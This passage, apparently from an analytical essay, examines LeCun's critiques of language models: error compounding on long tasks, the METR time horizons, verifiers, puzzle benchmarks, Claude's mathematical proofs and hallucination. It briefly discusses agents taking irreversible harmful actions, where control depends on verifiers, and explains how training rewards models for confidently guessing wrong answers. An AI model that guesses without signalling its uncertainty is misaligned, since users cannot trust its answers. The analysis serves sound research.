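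Newer experiments show that a longer task can make each step harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued. A later experiment looked at runs that were correct through step 18. The model made an error on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of those runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model had a larger drop, with its accuracy on the first 48 steps falling by 31.5 percentage points when the chain had 96. For these models, the error rate e depends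 on the length n, so LeCun's formula would overestimate success on long tasks if it used an error rate measured on short ones.

### Errors that repetition cannot fix

If a model's earlier output causes it to make errors, an obvious remedy is to hide that output. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried this on two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers called the model separately for each move, giving it the winning strategy and the current position but not the earlier moves.

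This generally worked better than having the model write the whole solution, but it created what Pushkin and Abbé call a "no-recovery bottleneck". A model that isn't shown its past moves can't detect mistakes in them. This mattered little in the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, because OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move, and a majority vote over several attempts removed most of those errors. In Checkers Jumping, the model was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones.

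Voting can't correct a model's errors on moves like those. If a model picks the right one of two options 90% of the time, the majority of three votes is right 97% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more votes pushes that figure toward zero. Different models mostly failed on different moves, so the difficulty came from the particular model rather than the puzzle.

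Pushkin and Abbé's solution is to look ahead only when needed. If several independent attempts agree on a move, the system plays it. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the system picks the most common choice for the current move across these longer sequences. Looking ahead helps because a bad move tends to lead to a contradiction a few moves later. With lookahead, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, which takes 195 moves. Without it, the system failed beyond n = 11, or 143 moves. LeCun could fairly reply that predicting a move's consequences before committing to it is close to what he means by planning, although here an ordinary language model makes the predictions.

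*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers about long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It doesn't find that models do better on long tasks than independent compounding would predict. One benchmark it discusses has models run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a loop from which it rarely recovers, and the collapses don't coincide with the model running out of room for text. In the two-state model, r seems to be high for small slips and close to zero for a few large ones, and nobody can yet predict well which kind will occur in a given run.

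### Do agents have a half-life?

Most work, unlike some puzzles, doesn't have steps that can be counted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human professionals attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, each agent tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can keep running.

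Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule explained METR's early data well. Under this rule, an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

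If an agent's failure rate is constant, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from their performance on long ones.

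Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that adds a number k to the formula:

success rate = 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimate was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under the constant rate. It also fails more often on short tasks, succeeding on 84% of those a tenth as long as its horizon instead of 93%.

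Zhao shows that these curves can't establish that agents become steadier as they get further into a task. If half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 0.1%, about 5% of runs fail in the first minute. After an hour, nearly all the runs on the riskier tasks have ended, and the failure rate among the remaining runs is 0.12% per minute, although no task has become safer. Zhao proves that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

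Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether failures come from the task or from chance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had an independent 50% chance on every task of roughly that length, it would succeed in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them, and fail in all six on fewer than 2%. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Most of its failures therefore depended on which task it was given rather than on random errors during the attempt.

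*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation for this pattern. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. On this view, agents fail at long tasks more because those tasks tend to contain something hard than because they offer more chances to slip. In the simplest version, the success rate is 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. At ten times the horizon, the success rate is still 9%, while a constant failure rate would leave 0.1%. The post reports that this model fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate does. If this is right, an agent's success still declines with length, but not exponentially.

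### The latest time horizons

Time horizons have grown quickly whichever curve is right. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

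On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days, or nearly seven months.

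The growth in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-estimated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in task length is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

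These results are hard to reconcile with the "doomed" slide. An agent might well write 100,000 tokens while doing work that would take a human a week. To succeed half the time without repairing errors, it could make a fatal mistake on only about seven tokens in a million. Either such mistakes are already that rare, or the agent repairs most of them. METR's 2025 paper supports the second explanation. METR read through failed runs and saw that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes, while older ones had kept repeating actions that didn't work.

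### How checking changes the exponent

Agents recover most reliably when something outside the model tells them they have made a mistake. Suppose a model with a 1% error rate writes 1,000 tokens in 20 blocks of 50, and a perfect verifier checks each block before the model goes on. A block comes out right 60.5% of the time. If the model may try each block up to ten times, the chance that it gets through a given block is 99.991%, and the chance that it completes all 20 is

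(1 − 0.395¹⁰)²⁰ = 99.8%

Without the checks, the chance was 1 in 23,000. With them, the exponent is the number of blocks instead of the number of tokens, and the base is very close to 1. The model needs about 1.65 attempts per block on average, so it writes only about 65% more text to achieve this reliability.

The checks have to come while the model is still writing. If the verifier can examine only the finished text, the model needs about 23,000 complete attempts on average, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a check after every block, the amount of writing grows in proportion to the length. Software and formal mathematics suit language models well because they allow such checks. A programmer can run tests after every change, and a proof checker can approve one lemma at a time. These checks are how a text as long as Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked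 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, can be free of errors even though Claude makes mistakes.

Real verifiers make mistakes too. If the verifier in this example wrongly accepts 1% of bad blocks and the model can retry without limit, the finished text is fully correct 88% of the time. If it accepts 5%, that falls to 53%. Errors multiply again, but the rate now depends mostly on the verifier. Retries also don't help when the model has no chance of getting a block right, as with o4-mini on its worst moves or GPT-5 on the tasks it failed six times out of six. A verifier is still useful in those cases because it reports the failure instead of letting a wrong answer through.

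In Miranda's view, the important comparison is between language models with a verifier and those without one. LeCun's formula describes only models without a verifier, but the alternative he proposes, an architecture he calls objective-driven AI, would need to outperform models that have one.

### Where no verifier exists

Much valuable work can't be checked by running a test. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness, but they aren't evidence that errors multiply with length, since judging a single argument is a short task. The models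 may have poor judgment at every step.

The multiplication argument does apply to long work in which nobody can tell until the end, or ever, whether a given step was sound. Recovery then depends on the model detecting its own mistakes. It can do this fairly well when two methods should give the same answer, as in multiplying 17 by 24. It has much less evidence of a mistake when it has misinterpreted a client's request, because every later step may be consistent with the misinterpretation. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. For such work r may be small, and nobody has measured it well, because measuring it would require a verifier that such work lacks.

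The argument that errors multiply is strongest for actions that can't be undone, which is also where it bears on control. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something irreversible and harmful each time it acts, the chance that it has done so at least once after 10,000 actions is 63%. That total includes the actions of every running copy of the agent, so a company running a thousand copies reaches it after ten actions each. A verifier helps only if it recognises the harm before the agent carries out the action.

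## Whether language models reason, and how reliably

LeCun's second premise is that language models don't truly reason, no matter how low their error rate falls. Reasoning means reaching a conclusion by steps that would also hold in new cases. For example, if every key on the red ring opens a door on the third floor, and this key is on the red ring, then this key opens a door on the third floor. The same step works for badges and laboratories, or for made-up words.

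A model can also get the right answer by recalling it, which testing it on new problems exposes. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching. If the doors are glass and the contestant has picked the one with the prize, switching is a mistake. A model that still recommends switching has only remembered the famous answer. Fluent imitation is a different failure, in which the model writes something that looks like a proof but the conclusion doesn't follow from the steps. Checking each step exposes this failure.

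Reliability is how often the result is right, and whether the model can detect its errors. A student who works problems out and gets a third of them right is reasoning, but unreliably. LeCun uses "reasoning" more narrowly, to mean searching through imagined courses of action. But if only one method counts as reasoning, no result obtained by another method could be evidence of reasoning.

### Apple's puzzles

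The best-known experimental case against reasoning in language models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It used four puzzles that could be made harder by changing one number while the rules stayed the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, where clients and their bodyguards cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another client's bodyguard unless their own is there too. A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see where a solution first went wrong.

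"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that reason before answering with closely matched models that don't. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better, using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around ten disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

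The scoring makes the collapse look more sudden than it may have been, because one wrong move spoils a whole solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and needs ten tokens to write a move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 1,270 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 10,230 |
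| 13 | 8,191 | practically zero | 81,910 |

This model would have about even odds of solving the puzzle with seven disks and almost no chance with ten, even though its grasp of the method would be the same.

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of Claude and later described as a joke. It contained errors, but some of its objections were sound. Model outputs sometimes stated that a list of moves was being cut short because of its length, so an incomplete list didn't show that the model couldn't continue. Models could also write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. And the Apple researchers had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

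Output limits explain less than Lawsen suggested. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few for the 13-disk puzzle in the table but ample for ten disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), models worked through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that length mattered less, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. When the same researchers kept only the solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than a hundred pairs.

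That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a puzzle that large is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then a simple routine works: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the cycle repeats. The version with three pairs and a boat for two takes only 11 moves but has no such routine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it but nearly always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of the three-pair puzzle are rare on the web. The contrast between the two puzzles is their best evidence that the models relied on recall, and neither of Lawsen's objections applies to it.

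Later systems can carry out a long method without failing. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They called a small OpenAI model separately for each move and took votes among its answers. The prompt contained the strategy, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have found it. The Apple study showed that models from early 2025 were unreliable over long solutions and weak on an unfamiliar puzzle, but not that they never reason.

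### Planning without writing anything down

LeCun has also said that no reasoning happens inside the network while it produces a single token. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how much a model can work out before it writes anything. They used the star-graph puzzle but asked only for the first point on the arm that ends at the goal. All the arms have the same length and shape, so a model can beat chance only by tracing the path internally. An arm of three points counts as three planning steps.

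Each model trained on puzzles of only one depth, so it couldn't build up from easier ones. The researchers counted a model as able to handle a given depth if it clearly beat guessing, even by a small margin.

| Model and method | Planning steps |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with extra training on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off | 7 |
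| Best models trained at five steps, then tested on longer puzzles | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the backward trace | 20, the most tried |

In the small transformer, successive layers attended to points further and further back along the path from the goal, so the literal claim that nothing happens inside the network is wrong. But scale helped surprisingly little. Going from 1.6 million weights to GPT-4o added two steps, although the larger models did much better on puzzles with many arms.

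Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on five steps could go on to solve eight. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hard part is discovering the method when training rewards only a right final answer. The limit also depends on the training data, since they cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps internally from a mixture of short and long puzzles. The limit therefore applies to what models discover on their own, and a developer who tried to teach deeper hidden planning might well succeed.

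Models can get around the limit by writing out their reasoning. Those that wrote out the trace needed only 20 training updates to solve puzzles with 20 steps. LeCun is right that written reasoning makes up for something the models lack, much as paper does for a person multiplying long numbers, but the written steps are still reasoning if they are valid.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a harder test than puzzles, because an open problem has no answer to recall. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic,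 proved it in November 2026 with an unreleased version of Claude, according to Forshaw (2026) in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but it found a new result about the zeta function. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

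Alpöge described the division of labour in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes. The work started from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. The argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. One can find this for polynomials by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of which was itself new, and guided the work to the corresponding case in the real problem.

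From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In the letter's one example of Claude's contribution, the two were using theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, as a substitute for multiplicity. Claude suggested chaining them together, with √X links for a weighted count of primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and counted tens of such moments. The letter's timeline covers 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November.

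Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after confirming four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had examined it.
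2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

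A computer can't settle whether a formal statement captures what people had in mind. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor stress this limit in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* and advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements themselves. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was easy to settle because experts had agreed on the statement before anyone had a proof.

### A counterexample with less human help

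Claude needed less help with the invariant subspace problem. When a ball turns about its axis, the axis stays in place. More generally, every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps some line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on such a space, meaning one that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself.

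Earlier work on the invariant subspace problem contained no reliable answer to copy. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that mathematicians proved in 1954 and 1973 that the answer is yes for some classes of operators, and in the 1980s that it is no for a kind of space more general than Hilbert spaces. In 2013, two mathematicians announced a proof that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces, but withdrew it when a gap appeared. Per Enflo, who had helped settle the more general case, posted a paper in 2023 that also argued the answer is yes.

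On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper signed by Claude that constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Claude built the operator as the limit of a sequence of operators, each extending a simpler one on a larger finite-dimensional space. To prove that it has no such subspace, Claude assumed that one exists and derived a contradiction.

According to the paper's closing note, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. Claude drew on a construction it had read on 5 November, from an OpenAI result about a weaker property. That construction uses projections to keep separate blocks of the operator apart, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block through small perturbations. Mathematicians often do good work by adapting someone else's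 construction to a harder problem, which requires knowing which parts will still work.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check of the Lean version, which has only 3,753 lines. The auditors rebuilt it from source, ran it through three proof checkers, and confirmed that its statement concerns Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and the proof failed as expected. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a walkthrough for human readers.

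This counts as reasoning by the definition above. The problem was open, so Claude couldn't have recalled the solution, and every step is valid, so the proof isn't just an imitation of one.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus replied to the Riemann proof on 22 November, two days after its release and before Anthropic published the counterexample. He made several objections, some of which hold up better than others.

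He argued that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge had guided it throughout. Alpöge's own account and Claude's earlier failure support much of this. After Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, the blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) went further, describing Claude as "an inanimate tool in the hand of a mathematician", like a piece of chalk. But that comparison leaves out Claude's mathematical suggestions, such as the length of a chain of theta lifts. Human guidance also can't explain the invariant subspace proof, which the model found before the researchers read and confirmed it. People still chose which problems were worth the computing time, but that is a different contribution from finding the argument.

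Marcus also credited Lean, which he calls a special-purpose symbolic system, and Mathlib, which holds over two million lines that people wrote over several years. The Riemann proof does combine a neural network with symbolic rules, as he favours. Lean can fill in some routine steps by itself, but mostly it accepts or rejects what it receives. The number of possible proofs is far too large for blind guessing to succeed, so something other than Lean has to supply the ideas worth checking.

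Mathlib's contribution is harder to judge. Claude can write material that the library lacks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, turned the known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. But line counts overstate Claude's contribution. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau and colleagues had used Claude to cut the announced proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to 自由時報's *Claude再推進黎曼猜想研究 1700萬行證明程式碼大幅縮減至7.6萬行* (2026). The shortened proof is small compared with Mathlib's two million lines, which fits Marcus's argument.

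It fits another of his objections less well. He called the original proof, at 250,000 pages, "hardly elegant" and said he had heard of no new techniques in it. The short version would fill about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page. Alpöge's letter describes new techniques, though other mathematicians will need time to learn from them.

Marcus then compared the proof to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 with a brute-force method that had little use elsewhere. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write letters and software. In 2026 it produced results in number theory, algebra and operator theory. The comparison is fairer if Marcus means that success in pure mathematics needn't carry over to other work.

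His best objection is that answers in most fields can't be checked the way they can in mathematics. A proof checker examines every step of a proof within hours. No comparable tool exists for a business plan or a diagnosis, and a clinical trial can take years. This affects training as well as use, since reinforcement learning on verified answers works best where a verifier exists.

Formal checking isn't always necessary. Anthropic's researchers could confirm the five-page argument by reading it. The Jacobian counterexample was a polynomial formula, which anyone can test by algebra. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that others had verified it by the next morning. But nobody could have read 17 million lines. The longer and stranger an AI's argument is, the more its users depend on a mechanical check, and most fields don't have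 one.

### Answers that nobody checks

Without a check on a model's answers, users have to rely on the model to indicate when it might be wrong. Leading models still differ widely in how well they do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives them difficult factual questions and allows "I don't know" as a response. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", and calls this the hallucination rate.

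*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of such questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, late October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so they don't show what share of all its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. That makes about six wrong answers. A second model that answers only 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest makes about seven errors. The first model is more useful overall, but when it doesn't produce the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one with no sign that it may be unreliable.

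The test measures whether a model knows facts and is willing to admit ignorance, not how well it reasons. A model can be excellent at one and poor at the other. In an example from Mowshowitz, someone asked Claude, just as the Riemann proof was coming out, how likely such an effort was to succeed within a 40-day window. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". On reflection, it recognised that being asked was itself a hint that something might have happened.

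### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages of training. In pre-training, the errors come from facts that follow no pattern and so can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate on such facts is at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong.

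The link between facts seen once and errors comes from a statistical idea Alan Turing worked on during the Second World War. When many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. A model that has learned what birthdays look like will give a plausible but nearly always wrong date for a person it has never read about.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, however small the chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance, for example, averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

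Reinforcement learning with the same scores has the same effect. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, saying "I don't know" seven times and guessing correctly once. The average score is 0.125, and the GRPO formula gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 and each honest reply an advantage of −0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to guess.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models when it published the paper. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. A version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

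Kalai and colleagues propose changing tests so that the model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If the model is exactly 90% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as from declining, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% confident. They want the main benchmarks to adopt such rules, because developers will otherwise keep training models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

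This account fits the wide range of rates that Artificial Analysis found. If predicting one token at a time made guessing unavoidable, Gemini 4 Argon couldn't have a rate of 4%. But somebody can only penalise a wrong answer if they know it is wrong, which is easy to establish for a birthday and much harder for legal advice or a research plan.

The claim that language models can't reason is wrong about the systems now in use, which combine prediction with reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning steps. LeCun could keep the claim by refusing to call those systems language models, but then his premise would no longer apply to what the leading companies are building. The claim that their reasoning can't be trusted without a check is much better supported. A model that can solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades may still invent an answer to a simple factual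 question, and in most fields the person asking has no quick way to tell a correct answer from an invented one.

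## Whether text is enough to learn how the world works

A system could reason well and still know too little about the physical world to use its reasoning. LeCun's third premise is that a model trained only on text will always have this problem, because most of what people and animals know about the world is never put into words.

### Counting the bytes

LeCun has for years backed this premise with a calculation, which IT之家 went through when a clip of him explaining it circulated in November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second. LeCun bases the last figure on roughly a million fibres per eye, each carrying about one byte per second, according to Gamble's *AI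 for the Real World*.

text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

Twenty trillion tokens of text come to 60 terabytes. LeCun rounds both sides of his comparison to about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The two numbers are about equal, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They do support the claim that more visual data is available than text. Developers have already used most of the public text, while a hundred children together take in a hundred times as much visual data as one, and cameras can always record more. But LeCun's "never" assumes that bytes measure how much there is to learn, and they only measure storage. By his count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text.

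Compressing both sides would remove some of this repetition. Video compresses very well, although the eye has already done some compression, since more than a hundred million light-sensitive cells feed those million fibres. A language model's loss measures how much text compresses. If the average loss is 2 in the natural-log units used earlier, each token holds about 2.9 bits that the model couldn't predict, compared with the 24 bits it takes to store. The 90 terabytes would shrink to about 11. Even then the comparison wouldn't measure usefulness, because no program can compress the static on an untuned television, yet nobody learns anything from watching it.

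LeCun's own account of video makes the byte count less persuasive. He told Gamble that you can predict that a pen balanced on your hand will fall when you let go, but not which way it will fall or the exact pixels of the next frame. In his view, a good learner should discard such unpredictable details. If so, it should discard a large part of the child's 115 terabytes.

Text often condenses many observations that people have already made. A harbour's tide table summarises years of measurements in a few pages, and medical journals record what happened when doctors gave one group of patients a drug and another group a placebo. No four-year-old has seen evidence like this. But writers leave out what every reader knows, such as that a cup moves when somebody moves the tray under it. A child can also push the cup and see what happens, which a model can't do while training on text.

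Children who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, so that data can't be necessary for human-level intelligence. But these children still touch, hear and move around, so their development doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument that doesn't depend on quantities. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander.

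The octopus manages small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, it can reply plausibly with praise. Then she says a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the link between words and what speakers use them to communicate. They accept that a system also trained on other data, such as images, might learn it.

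One reply is that the octopus has seen too little text. It has overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has read survival guides and accounts of bear attacks, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can answer that the model is only rearranging what people wrote, but they are then arguing about whether the model understands its advice, and no longer predicting that the advice will be bad.

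Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. An aunt is a parent's sister, and someone can know this without having met an aunt. Most people who talk sensibly about uranium have never seen any. On this view, text can teach a large part of meaning because it is full of such relations.

This reply has some experimental support, partly from LeCun's own work. A neural network represents each text or image as a long list of numbers, which works like a position in space, with similar items close together. If the relations between words mirror the relations between things, the text and image spaces should have similar shapes. Rotating one might then line it up with the other, without any captioned pictures as a guide. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports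 results on a benchmark that tries this with unmatched images and captions. With language models of up to 8 billion weights, the right label out of 100 was among the top five guesses up to 56% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. So an octopus that came to the surface might work out many of the words for what it saw.

Press coverage described this study's main result as a small model forming a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The researchers took 1,024 images with accompanying texts. For each item, they found the ten most similar items according to a text model and the ten most similar according to an image model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, and 18.4% for the small model. Chance would give about 1%.

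The small model learned from the texts that accompany 940 million web images, using one of LeCun's methods, which matches two descriptions of the same scene instead of predicting tokens. On the same texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same overlap. This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn which scenes resemble each other, but poor evidence that text is the problem, because the model with the better result also learned from text.

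### Predicting well without a world model

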